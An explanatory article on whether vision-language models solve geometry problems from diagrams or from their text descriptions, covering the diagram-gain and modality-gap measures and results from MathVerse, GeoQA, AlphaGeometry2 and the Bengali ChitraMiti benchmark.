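# Diagram or description: what multimodal language models use to solve geometry problems, and how benchmarks tell the two apart

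## What a geometry problem says in words and what it shows in its diagram

Geometry problems are a standard test for AI systems that handle both text and images. A typical problem consists of a few sentences and a diagram. The sentences may repeat what the diagram shows, add facts it lacks, or leave out facts it contains. A correct answer alone does not show whether the system used the diagram, the sentences or both.

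Most of the systems discussed here are vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. A language model learns from large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. Some papers call vision-language models multimodal large language models. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and report accuracy, the percentage of problems a model gets right. A model may get high accuracy on geometry problems with diagrams without being able to read the diagrams, because the text may contain everything it needs. To test for this, researchers give a model several versions of the same problem that divide the facts differently between the text and the diagram, and compare the accuracies.

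### How a model takes in a diagram

A language model works on tokens, each of which is a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for a word or part of a word, so an image must first be converted into a series of such vectors. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder extracts vectors from the image and a projector converts them to the format of the language model. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a vector for each, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model then averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain. Each of these covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which in a geometry diagram can hold a corner, its letter, the ends of two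 lines, the arc that marks an angle and half of a number. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that pass the patches straight to the language model, which must then learn to interpret the image without a separate encoder.

A detail can disappear at any of these steps. It can be lost when it falls on the border between two patches. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to recover coloured grids from the encoder's output, and the classifiers recovered cells inside one patch more accurately than cells split by a border. A detail can also be lost in the projector. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the projected ones and found that the image areas with the greatest loss predicted where models struggled.

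The language model can also fail to use visual detail that the encoder has captured. In *Grid2Matrix*, classifiers recovered every cell of 32-by-32 grids from the encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. But the complete model got only 35% of the cells right when it wrote out a 12-by-12 grid, where guessing among three colours gives 33%. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with drawings of nodes and arrows. Qwen3-VL-8B named an arrow's direction correctly 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, although a simple classifier could recover the direction from the model's internal states. Some larger commercial models do better. In the grid test, Gemini 3 Flash copied 97.3% of the 9-by-9 grids without error, but GPT-5-mini copied none without error.

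A common error with geometry diagrams is to read a number correctly but attach it to the wrong angle. *CVIF* (Kang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces this error to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs some tokens more heavily than others. In its example, three lines meet at a corner B labeled 43°. The model's later layers concentrate on the letter B and the symbols around it and make too little use of the line BD, so the model cannot determine which pair of lines encloses the 43° angle. Steering attention toward the corners and the lines that meet there, without retraining the model, raised its score for describing diagrams on a set of plane geometry problems from 77.85 to 85.58 out of 100. At least some of the detail missing from its earlier descriptions had therefore reached the model.

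### One problem and its three kinds of fact

In an example problem, AB is a diameter of a circle, C is a point on the circle, and angle CAB measures 35 degrees. The task is to find angle ABC.

By Thales' theorem, a triangle with its corners on a circle and a diameter as one side has a right angle at the opposite corner, so angle ACB is 90 degrees. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, so angle ABC is 180 − 90 − 35 = 55 degrees.

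The facts that go into this solution differ in how easily a solver could get them from a drawing:

- **Plainly visible facts.** There is a circle, the points A, B and C lie on it, and straight lines join them into a triangle. Anyone who can see the drawing has these facts.
- **Relations that a solver must infer from the picture.** AB is a diameter. To know this from the drawing, a solver has to notice that the line AB passes through the centre.
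- **Measurements.** Angle CAB is 35 degrees. A solver gets this from a number, either in the text or beside the angle in the drawing.

This sorting follows Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MathVerse*, who named the three kinds descriptive information, implicit property and essential condition.

The solution needs a fact of each kind. Without the diameter, A, B and C could be any three points on a circle with a 35-degree angle at A, and angle ABC could be anything between 0 and 145 degrees. Without the 35-degree angle, ABC could be anything between 0 and 90 degrees. If C need not lie on the circle, Thales' theorem no longer applies, and the range is again 0 to 145 degrees.

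What a solver can see and what they must infer depends on the drawing. If a dot O marks the centre on the line AB, a solver hardly has to infer that AB is a diameter. Without the dot, the solver must judge by eye that AB passes through the centre, and a line that narrowly misses it looks the same. The right angle at C belongs to none of the three kinds, because it is a conclusion and not a given. An accurate drawing still shows it, so a solver who has never heard of Thales could see the right angle and subtract. A solver could also get 55 degrees by measuring the angle with a protractor, or by always subtracting from 90 when a triangle has one given angle, without understanding the problem. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence of how the solver reached it, so the studies compare accuracies over hundreds or thousands of problems.

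### Four conditions and two differences

Each problem can be given to a model in four versions, with or without a diagram and with or without a description, meaning text that states what the diagram shows. The versions of the circle problem look like this.

| Condition | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only | Find angle ABC. | None |
| Diagram-only | Find angle ABC. | A circle with centre O; the line AB through O; C on the circle, joined to A and B; "35°" inside the angle at A |
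| Description-only | A, B and C lie on a circle, and straight lines join them. AB is a diameter. Angle CAB measures 35 degrees. Find angle ABC. | None |
| Combined | The same text as in the description-only condition | The same picture as in the diagram-only condition |

Nobody can solve the question-only version, so any correct answers come from guessing, remembering the problem from training data, or finding a hint in the wording. With four answer options, random guessing gives 25% accuracy on average. Question-only accuracy is therefore the baseline for the other three versions.

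Two differences between the accuracies carry most of the argument in this field:

*Diagram gain* = accuracy in the combined condition − accuracy in the description-only condition

*Modality gap* = accuracy in the description-only condition − accuracy in the diagram-only condition

The diagram gain is how much more accurate a model is when it gets the diagram as well as the description. The modality gap is how much more accurate it is when it works from the description than from the diagram. Here are both for two invented models, with accuracies in percent and differences in percentage points.

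| | Question-only | Diagram-only | Description-only | Combined | Diagram gain | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10 | 50 | 70 | 72 | 72 − 70 = 2 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| Model Y | 10 | 12 | 70 | 72 | 72 − 70 = 2 | 70 − 12 = 58 |

The two models have the same diagram gain but differ greatly in how well they read diagrams. Model X answers half the problems from the picture alone, 40 points above its floor, so it can read diagrams. Model Y is only 2 points above its floor and can barely read them. A model that can read diagrams may therefore still have a small diagram gain. It may ignore the picture, find nothing in it that the description had not already supplied, or use it to solve some problems while misreading it and failing about as many others. If Model X had scored 64 in the combined condition, its diagram gain would be −6, meaning that the picture hurt more than it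 helped.

A gain of 2 points can also be due to chance. Researchers need an equivalence test to show that a gain is negligible, and not merely too small for the study to detect. This test checks whether the difference lies within a margin fixed in advance.

### The same facts, but not the same effort

The modality gap is informative only if the description and the diagram contain the same facts. If the drawing of the circle lacked the label 35°, every solver would fail in the diagram-only condition, and the gap would reflect the missing number rather than a weakness in the solver. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a solver can infer everything in either one from the other. Two informationally equivalent representations are also computationally equivalent if any conclusion that a solver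 can draw quickly and easily from one can be drawn as quickly and easily from the other. A diagram and a text can be informationally equivalent but require very different amounts of work from the solver.

According to Larkin and Simon, text and diagrams differ in how a solver finds information. A text is a list that the solver has to search for each fact. A diagram usually places related items together, so a solver who looks at one corner finds the lines, the angle and the label there at once. A diagram also shows objects that a text leaves implicit. In Larkin and Simon's geometry example, two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and meet at a point between them. One of the crossing lines bisects the part of the other that lies between the parallels, and the task is to prove that the resulting two triangles are congruent (identical in shape and size). The text names no angles and mentions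 the triangles only in the statement to prove. Larkin and Simon wrote a computer program that worked from the sentences. It began with 15 items and took 41 steps to add 78 more, covering the points, segments, angles and triangles visible in the drawing. The geometric reasoning then took five steps and added ten items. On their account, a person with the diagram gets the 78 items with almost no effort.

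The circle problem is a smaller example of the same difference. Its description doesn't mention a triangle or an angle at C, but its diagram shows both. A solver working from the words must identify them before applying Thales' theorem.

Larkin and Simon's assumption that seeing takes no effort is about people. They said that diagrams help only those who have the right procedures for using them, and gave the example of physics students who refuse to draw diagrams because they cannot yet reason from one. A vision-language model that attaches the 35-degree label to the wrong corner is in a similar position. The words may be easier for such a model to use than the diagram, the reverse of the advantage Larkin and Simon described for people. The philosopher David Waszek (2023) argues in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* that Simon's approach compares representations only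 together with a particular way of using them. A modality gap therefore describes one model on one set of problems, and a better model can have a smaller gap on the same diagrams.

Benchmark builders usually use a weaker condition than Larkin and Simon's. They treat two versions of a problem as information-equivalent if a solver can recover every fact needed for the answer from either version. The circle drawing shows which side of AB the point C is on and the description does not, but the answer is 55 degrees either way. A drawing without the centre dot meets the weaker condition only if the solver accepts that a line that looks like a diameter is one.

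### Whether a solver needs the diagram

Researchers disagree about how much the diagram matters. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Scientific Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call vision mandatory in language models for geometry because geometry problems combine text and diagrams. An experiment with people supports this view. For *GeoQA*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) collected 4,998 multiple-choice problems from Chinese middle-school exams and asked ten students, all of whom had scored in the top 1% of the national university entrance exam, to solve problems from the set. For each problem, the students first saw only the text and could draw their own figure. They then received the real diagram and answered again, with two minutes in total for both attempts. They got 63.0% right with the text alone and 92.3% with the text and diagram. The increase was largest for problems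 about angles, from 58.0% to 94.2%, and smaller for problems about lengths, from 71.7% to 90.5%.

The increase of 29.3 points is not a diagram gain in the sense defined above, because the exam texts were not complete descriptions. Chen and colleagues note that the diagrams supply essential information absent from the text, such as the relative position of points and lines. Part of the increase therefore comes from facts the students did not have before and part from the ease of reasoning with a good figure, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The students also answered in the same order every time, so their second answers benefited from the thinking they had done for the first. These effects are unlikely to account for all of such a large increase, but they make it harder to interpret.

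On the same benchmark, the diagrams that helped the students so much did not help the software of 2021. A program that wrote out solution steps reached 54.4% from the text alone and 52.5% with features of the diagram added. One would expect this from Larkin and Simon's account, since the program could not use the diagrams. These programs predate today's vision-language models, so the figures are of historical interest only.

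The opposite view comes from work on AlphaGeometry2, a Google DeepMind system that solved 42 of 50 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2000 to 2024, more than the average gold medallist. Its language model proposes extra points to add to the figure, and its symbolic engine, a program, derives new facts by fixed rules. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, also trained versions of the language model that received an image of the diagram along with the text. Used alone, such a model solved no more olympiad problems than the text-only version. It helped only in combination with other models, because it proposed slightly different extra points.

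The researchers offer several explanations. Olympiad diagrams are crowded, and cutting them into patches may destroy spatial information. The researchers also argue that diagrams are "not critical to solving geometry problems", because many contestants reliably solve hard ones by calculation, with complex numbers or trigonometry.

The experiment supports a narrower claim, because AlphaGeometry2 uses a numerical diagram even when it receives no image. Before the search begins, the system computes coordinates for every point. The symbolic engine uses them to check, for example, whether two triples of points run in the same direction, clockwise or counterclockwise. The language model receives, as text, a list of facts that hold numerically in the figure. The experiment therefore added an image to a very full description, so it measured something close to a diagram gain, which was about zero.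 The argument from human practice shows that a contestant can finish a proof by calculation, but not that contestants would do as well if they could not draw.

Which of the two views fits a problem depends on whether a reader could draw the figure from the words alone. This is possible for Olympiad problems, whose texts define each point and line and whose contestants draw the figure themselves. It is also possible for the circle problem in its description-only form. A diagram may make such problems easier for a person, but it adds no fact that the solution needs. Many school exam problems don't give enough information in the text to draw the figure. If the circle problem read "Find angle ABC in the figure", or gave the 35 degrees in the text but showed the diameter only in the drawing, it could not be solved without the picture.

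*FormalAnalyticGeo* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 73.1% of problems about curves in a coordinate system when given the image and 42.0% from the text alone. On circles, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 85.3% to 33.0% without the image. We would expect drops this large if the text leaves out facts that the diagram shows.

A third approach suggests that even exam problems require the facts in the diagram, but not necessarily the diagram itself. *Concise Geometric Description as a Bridge* (2026) says that language models cannot solve plane geometry problems without access to the diagram, but it trains one model to convert the diagram into a short formal description from which a language model then reasons. The solver does not need to see the diagram if this description is accurate. But if the description puts a 33° label on the wrong angle, an error the paper documents in current vision-language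 models, the solver starts from a false fact even when its reasoning is correct.

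## Moving the facts from the text to the picture in steps: MathVerse

MathVerse, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, contains 2,612 school problems with diagrams. Annotators rewrote each problem in six versions that move facts from the text to the picture. If a model's accuracy falls as facts move into the picture, it was probably relying on the text.

A small pilot experiment led to this design. Zhang and colleagues suspected that existing benchmarks repeat too much of the diagram in the text. They randomly chose 40 problems each from GeoQA, MathVista (a mixed collection of mathematical tasks with images) and MMMU (college-level questions from many subjects). They tested three commercial and three open models on the 120 problems as published, without the sentences that repeat the diagram, and without the diagram. Most models lost a lot of accuracy when the repeated sentences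 were removed, and often did worse than they did without the diagram. The diagram still showed what those sentences had stated, so the models were not getting these facts from it. With only 120 problems, one changed answer moves a model's accuracy by almost a point, so the pilot was mainly a reason to build a larger test.

About two thirds of the MathVerse problems (1,746) are plane geometry. Another 332 are solid geometry, and 534 are about graphs of functions, so a MathVerse score does not measure geometry alone. Zhang and colleagues took 1,376 problems from three older geometry benchmarks, including GeoQA, and collected the other 1,236 from websites. All the problems are at high-school level, and 62% are multiple-choice.

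### The six versions

The annotators sorted the text of each problem into visible facts, relations and measurements, then removed one kind of fact or another. The circle problem would look like this.

| Version | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | A, B and C lie on a circle, and straight lines join them. AB is a diameter. Angle CAB measures 35 degrees. Find angle ABC. | The circle and the triangle, without the label 35° |
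| Text-lite | AB is a diameter. Angle CAB measures 35 degrees. Find angle ABC. | The same |
| Text-only | The same text as in the text-dominant version | None |
| Vision-intensive | Angle CAB measures 35 degrees. Find angle ABC. | The circle and the triangle, without the label 35° |
| Vision-dominant | AB is a diameter. Find angle ABC. | The circle and the triangle, with "35°" inside the angle at A |
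| Vision-only | Only an instruction to answer the question in the image | The labelled drawing, with "AB is a diameter. Find angle ABC." printed in the image |

The text-dominant version states everything in words and adds the diagram, so it matches the combined condition. The text-lite version omits from the text the facts that a solver can plainly see in the diagram. The text-only version keeps the full text and drops the diagram, which makes it a description-only condition. The vision-intensive version also removes the relation from the text, so the solver has to notice that AB passes through the centre. The vision-dominant version restores the relation to the text but moves the measurement into the diagram. The vision-only version moves all the remaining text into the image.

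The vision-intensive and vision-dominant versions both branch off from the text-lite version, and each removes something that the other keeps. The six versions therefore don't form a single sequence, and these two differ from each other in two ways at once.

Many original problems had too little text for this procedure. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report in the *Supplementary Material* that the annotators wrote extra descriptions for problems that had few, and in some problems moved a measurement from the diagram into the text. For example, one original problem gave only a 60-degree angle and asked for another angle. The annotators added that two lines are diameters and that a third angle is a right angle. The wording of the text-dominant version therefore depends partly on what the annotators thought worth stating.

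Sorting the facts also depends on judgement. In the circle problem, "AB is a diameter" counts as a relation that the solver must infer. But in the circle example that Zhang and colleagues print, "AB and CD are two diameters" counts as plainly visible, and only the fact that a chord is parallel to AB counts as a relation. Either choice is defensible, but the annotators' choice can make the text-lite version of a problem much harder or easier.

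### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

Zhang and colleagues score each solution in two ways. One is accuracy, which depends only on the final answer. The other is a score for the reasoning, which they call chain-of-thought evaluation. This section calls it the step score. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, reads only the model's output and lists its key steps. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images, then receives these steps with the question, the diagram and the correct answer, and marks each step 1 or 0. The formula is:

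*Step score* = 0.7 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.3 × (1 if the final answer is correct, 0 if not)

The list of steps includes the final answer, so the final answer counts twice. In a solution with six steps, it accounts for 0.7/6 + 0.3, or about 0.42, of the total score.

MathVerse scores the steps because a right answer can come from bad reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues analysed GPT-4V's solutions, they found that 15.3% of the text-dominant problems had a correct answer with partly or wholly wrong reasoning. But the step score depends on the judge, as one of their worked examples shows. In it, BC and ED are parallel, AB = 16, BE = 20, AC = x − 3 and CD = x + 5, and the task is to find CD. Qwen-VL-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, set up a wrong proportion, then made a second mistake in cross-multiplying that happened to produce the correct equation. It therefore reached the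 correct values, x = 35 and CD = 40.

GPT-4V marked only two of the six steps correct: the remark that the lines are parallel and the final answer. The score was therefore 0.7 × 2/6 + 0.3 = 0.53. GPT-4V missed the mistake in the cross-multiplication and gave no credit for x = 35 and CD = 40 because they came from a wrong equation. A judge that accepted those two values would have given 0.77. In another example, Qwen-VL-Max found the equation of a line but chose the wrong side of it as the shaded region. Four of its six steps were correct, but it scored 0.47, less than the first solution, which reached the right answer by luck.

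GPT-4V, the judge, also has trouble reading diagrams. Zhang and colleagues noticed that it misread graphs of functions, so annotators gave it a written description of the graph for each of the 534 function problems. They did not do this for the geometry problems. GPT-4V is also one of the models under test, so it grades its own solutions.

### The results of 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on a random subset of 788 problems, each in six versions, for a total of 4,728 questions. The table gives the accuracy of three models, in percent. GPT-4V dates from September 2023, and Qwen-VL-Max and the open model InternLM-XComposer2 from January 2024.

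| Version | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Max | InternLM-XComposer2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 54.7 | 30.7 | 22.3 | 71.2 |
| Text-lite | 41.4 | 26.1 | 17.0 | 70.9 |
| Text-only | 48.7 | 28.9 | 16.5 | 41.7 |
| Vision-intensive | 34.9 | 24.1 | 15.7 | 61.4 |
| Vision-dominant | 34.4 | 24.1 | 16.4 | 68.3 |
| Vision-only | 31.6 | 21.4 | 11.0 | 66.7 |

Random guessing scores 12.4% on MathVerse, assuming a random choice on multiple-choice problems and a blank on the others. This baseline therefore does not measure how well a model can do from the wording of the question alone, and MathVerse has no question-only condition that would.

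All three models are most accurate in the text-dominant version and least accurate in the vision-only version. GPT-4V loses 23.1 points between the two, while people lose 4.5. The people were ten college students who had not worked on the benchmark. Each student answered problems from only one version, so that they couldn't use facts they had seen in another. With ten students across six versions, at least two versions depended on a single student, so some of the differences in the last column may be differences between students. The students also gave only final answers, without written reasoning, which probably lowered their scores.

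### Do some models do better without the diagram?

MathVerse claims that some models gain more than five points when they do not get the diagram. The first version, a preprint, gives Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2 as examples and calls this a gain in accuracy, but the gains it reports are in the step score. The preprint and the version published at ECCV, a computer vision conference, also report different step scores for the same models.

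| Measure | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Max | InternLM-XComposer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step score, preprint | 63.1 → 60.3 | 42.8 → 47.9 | 36.9 → 42.5 |
| Step score, published version | 64.6 → 58.9 | 45.4 → 46.1 | 35.8 → 39.0 |
| Accuracy, both versions | 54.7 → 48.7 | 30.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 16.5 |

The first number in each cell is for the text-dominant version of the problems and the second is for the text-only version, which has the same text but no diagram. In the preprint, the step score rises without the diagram by 5.1 points for Qwen-VL-Max and 5.6 for InternLM-XComposer2. In the published paper, these gains are only 0.7 and 3.2 points. The accuracies are the same in the preprint and the published paper, and they fall without the diagram by 1.8 and 5.8 points. The 1.8-point fall is about 14 of the 788 problems and may be due to chance.

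The abstract of the published paper still claims a gain of more than five points in accuracy. Of the 15 vision-language models in its accuracy table, ten were less accurate without the diagram and five were more accurate. Four of those five gained between 0.9 and 2.2 points. Only Math-LLaVA, an open model trained on mathematical problems, gained more than five, from 21.2% to 35.7%. *Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later found the opposite for Math-LLaVA, with 49.0% accuracy with the diagram and 31.5% without it. The two papers' text-only scores are close, but their scores with the diagram are 28 points apart, so the original gain may come from how Zhang and colleagues ran the model with images.

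One possible reason the step score rises while accuracy falls is that a model with a diagram writes down what it sees, and each misreading counts as a wrong step. Without the diagram, the model repeats correct facts from the text, so it can score well on its steps and still miss the answer. If both measures rated the same solutions, the share of correct steps for InternLM-XComposer2 must have risen by about ten points in the preprint to outweigh the fall in correct answers.

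The two measures may not be based on the same solutions. The test data contain two prompts for each problem, one asking the model to reason first and the other to answer directly. The direct prompt's label resembles the one Zhang and colleagues use for accuracy without step scoring. If the accuracies come from direct answers, the two measures differ in whether the model reasoned first as well as in how GPT-4V marked its output.

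The preprint also gives two text-only accuracies for GPT-4V, 48.7% in its table and 41.1% in the text. The text presents the result as better than the 41.7% that people reached, which fits only the figure in the table. The published table also has 48.7%. The diagram gain is 6.0 points with 48.7% and 13.6 points with 41.1%.

The 2024 accuracy results suggest that most models gained a little from the diagram. They do not support the stronger claim that the diagram harms them.

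### What each comparison isolates

Comparing the versions in pairs shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. The table lists each change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Comparison | What changes | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Max | InternLM-XComposer2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant to text-only | The diagram disappears | −6.0 | −1.8 | −5.8 | −29.5 |
| Text-dominant to text-lite | Visible facts leave the text | −13.3 | −4.6 | −5.3 | −0.3 |
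| Text-lite to vision-intensive | Relations leave the text | −6.5 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −9.5 |
| Text-lite to vision-dominant | Measurements move into the diagram | −7.0 | −2.0 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Vision-dominant to vision-only | The remaining words move into the image | −2.8 | −2.7 | −5.4 | −1.6 |

**Removing the diagram.** This comparison gives the diagram gain with its sign reversed. If the text were complete, it would show how much a model uses the diagram to make reasoning easier, but the text is often incomplete. In the printed circle example, AB and CD are diameters of a circle with centre O, the chord DE is parallel to AB, and the arc DE measures 50 degrees. Angle BOC is 115 degrees if D lies nearer to B, and 65 degrees if D lies nearer to A. Only the diagram shows that 115 is right, so the text-only version is not information-equivalent to the diagram unless the answer options exclude 65.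 Gaps like this help explain why people lose 29.5 points without the diagram.

Other problems in the set can be solved without the figure. The documentation of EvalScope, a software toolkit for testing models, includes a MathVerse problem in which triangle ABC has angles of 80 degrees at A and 60 degrees at B, and a line DE parallel to BC meets AB at D and AC at E. A solver can work out from the words that angle CED is 140 degrees. The problem begins "As shown in the figure", but the text-only version has no figure. A model that asks for the missing figure instead of answering would fail the problem even if it could do the geometry.

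**Removing the visible facts.** GPT-4V loses 13.3 points when the description is missing and only 6.0 when the diagram is missing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it takes more of its visual information from the text than from the diagram. This is a fair reading, but their results for GPT-4, which received no images, show that GPT-4V also uses the diagram. GPT-4 scored 46.5% with the full text and 20.7% with the text-lite wording. GPT-4V scored 48.7% on the full text without a diagram, so the two models were about equally good at solving problems from words. On the text-lite wording, GPT-4V also had the diagram and scored 41.4%, twice GPT-4's score. The diagram therefore supplied many of the missing facts, though not all of them. Like the invented Model X in the previous section, GPT-4V can read diagrams despite its small diagram gain.

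Most models lose little accuracy when the relations are removed from the text, and Zhang and colleagues infer that models are fairly good at seeing spatial relations. This inference calls for caution, because people lose more in this comparison than in any other that keeps the diagram. A solver cannot be sure from a drawing that two lines are exactly parallel, so the drop combines failures to see the relation with reasonable refusals to assume it. Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2 also had little accuracy to lose, since they scored only 13.7 and 4.6 points above random guessing on the text-lite version.

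The vision-dominant version moves the measurements from the text to the picture, so to solve the problem a model must read "35°" and match it to the angle at A. Errors in either step affect accuracy in the same way, so the comparison cannot separate misreading a number from matching it to the wrong angle. Annotators also added the labels by hand, and the more crowded drawing may be harder to read in other ways.

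The vision-only version prints the question and any answer options in the image. A sentence such as "AB is a diameter" is still a sentence, but the model must now read it in the image. The vision-only score therefore tests reading printed text as well as reading a diagram. It does not show how well a model works from the diagram alone, because the image still states the relation in words.

None of MathVerse's six versions is truly diagram-only, with the question as text but no sentence about the diameter, so they can't be used to calculate the modality gap. The difference between text-only and vision-only accuracy (17.1 points for GPT-4V) is a rough substitute, because it also includes any accuracy lost in reading the question from the image.

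### Later models

The models scored above are now two to three years old. Sun and colleagues tested newer models on all six versions, and Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, tested newer models on all but the text-only version. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Model and study | Text-dominant | Text-lite | Text-only | Vision-intensive | Vision-dominant | Vision-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
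| GPT-4o (2024), Sun and colleagues | 61.2 | 52.9 | 54.7 | 46.5 | 47.0 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), Sun and colleagues | 65.2 | 55.3 | 57.0 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Sun and colleagues | 70.9 | 57.0 | 66.0 | 50.4 | 52.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), Sun and colleagues | 58.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 45.1 | 44.4 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), Lau and colleagues | 66.5 | 58.8 | – | 54.8 | 55.6 | 36.9 |

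These models still score lower on the vision-dominant version than on the text-dominant one. GPT-4V lost 20.3 points, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro lose a little over 14, Claude Sonnet 4 loses 18.4, and Qwen3-VL-8B loses 14.0 in one study and 10.9 in the other. The diagram gain is positive for all four models in the table that Sun and colleagues tested, at about 5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 6 for GPT-4o, 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Of the 15 models in their study, only Qwen2.5-VL-32B did better without the diagram, by 0.9 points.

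The two rows for Qwen3-VL-8B differ by about 8 to 11 points in four of the five versions they share, although the model and the problems appear to be the same. Prompts, answer checking and settings can evidently change a MathVerse score as much as moving to a new generation of models does. It is therefore safer to compare versions within one study than to compare scores across studies.

The vision-only column is the hardest to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 52.5% when the question is given as text and 18.5% when it is printed in the image, with the same labelled diagram in both cases. Its ability to do geometry does not change between the two, so it probably did not treat the printed words as its task, or something in the test setup went wrong.

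A training experiment supports the idea that much of the gap comes from reading the question. Lau and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on math problems printed as images of text, with no geometry diagrams. Its accuracy rose from 36.9% to 59.0% on the vision-only version and from 55.6% to 64.5% on the vision-dominant version, so the gap shrank from 18.7 points to 5.5. Most of the original gap therefore came from difficulty with problems printed as images, and is weak evidence about how well the model reads diagrams.

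Training on diagrams can also raise the vision-only score. *GeoSym127K* (2026) reports that training on computer-generated geometry problems raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from about 38% to about 60%. The paper calls the starting score an anomaly, but Sun and colleagues measured 37.7% and Lau and colleagues measured 36.9%, so the low score seems to be a stable property of this model. Because two different kinds of training have nearly the same effect, a higher vision-only score does not show whether a model has become better at reading words in images or at reading figures.

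Larger models do far better in this version. According to *GeoSym127K*, Qwen3-VL-235B scores over 73%, GPT-5 over 81%, Gemini 3 Pro over 85% and Qwen3.5-397B over 86%, all above the students' 66.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.7% in the study by Sun and colleagues, and the jump from there to Gemini 3 Pro is so large that some of it probably comes from differences in how the two teams ran the test.

*GeoSym127K* has no text-dominant scores for these models, so the size of their drop from the text-dominant to the vision-only version is unknown. But a model that scores over 86% on the vision-only version must have dropped by less than 14 points, even if it solved every text-dominant problem. The limit is just under 15 points for Gemini 3 Pro and just under 19 for GPT-5, whereas GPT-4o lost 24 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 33. The diagram gain of these larger models is unknown because calculating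 it requires text-only scores. EvalScope also leaves out the text-only version when it runs MathVerse, and reports accuracy on the other five.

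## Diagram, description or both: the ChitraMiti experiment

None of MathVerse's versions gives a model only the diagram and the question, so MathVerse cannot be used to measure a modality gap. ChitraMiti, a September 2026 benchmark of geometry problems in Bengali, was built to do so. Five vision-language models attempted each problem with the diagram only, with the diagram and a description, and with the description only. Based on an equivalence test, the paper concludes that the models did as well from the description alone as from both together.

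### The problems and their descriptions

ChitraMiti contains 12,874 plane geometry problems. Each has a diagram, a question, a description of the diagram and a correct answer. The researchers used 11,231 problems for training and 1,000 as a test set. For a separate textbook set of 500 problems, they cut diagrams and their questions by hand from the official class 6 to 10 textbooks of Bangladesh's National Curriculum and Textbook Board.

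The problems in the larger benchmark come from DeepVision-103K, a training set of school mathematics, although the researchers call the benchmark synthetic. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew the mathematics problems in *DeepVision-103K* from two public collections of real school problems. They used Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to discard questions that did not need the picture. They then had a smaller open model, MiMo-VL-7B, attempt each remaining problem eight times, and kept only those it solved between one and seven times. From this set, the ChitraMiti researchers picked out the plane geometry, took a random half of it, filtered out unsuitable items and had the questions translated into Bengali.

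Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a Google model, wrote the descriptions. Its instructions listed 15 attributes to cover:

- shapes, labelled points, lengths and angle sizes
- parallel and perpendicular lines, intersections and tangents
- shaded areas, special symbols such as right-angle marks, and relative positions
- the extent of compound regions, symmetry, shared centres, arcs and sectors
- any question printed in the diagram

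The output is a paragraph of Bengali prose, of the same kind as the description of the circle problem in the first section.

Three annotators checked 200 of the descriptions and corrected six, or 3%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With only 200 checked, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 1.4% and 6.4%, or 14 to 64 faulty descriptions in the test set. The correction rate counts mistakes, so it does not show how many descriptions lack a fact that the solution needs.

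### Results in the three conditions

The question appears in all three conditions, and the prompts ask for the final answer only. A program compares each answer with the correct one. When the program cannot parse an answer, another model judges whether the two mean the same thing. GPT-5.4-nano does this for four of the tested models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash does it for GPT-4o-mini.

The table gives accuracies in percent. The first three columns are for the 500 textbook problems, and the last is for the 1,000 test problems.

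| Model | Textbook, diagram-only | Textbook, combined | Textbook, description-only | Test set, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 33.0 | 39.6 | 36.6 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B (2026) | 35.0 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B (2024) | 16.8 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 21.8 | 28.4 | 25.0 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 28.6 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 19.2 |

On the test set, Gemma-4-26B, an open Google model, scored 28.7% with the diagram only and 34.0% both with the description only and with the two together, so its diagram gain was zero and its modality gap was 5.3 points. On the textbook set, its diagram gain was 2.4 points and its modality gap was 7.8 points.

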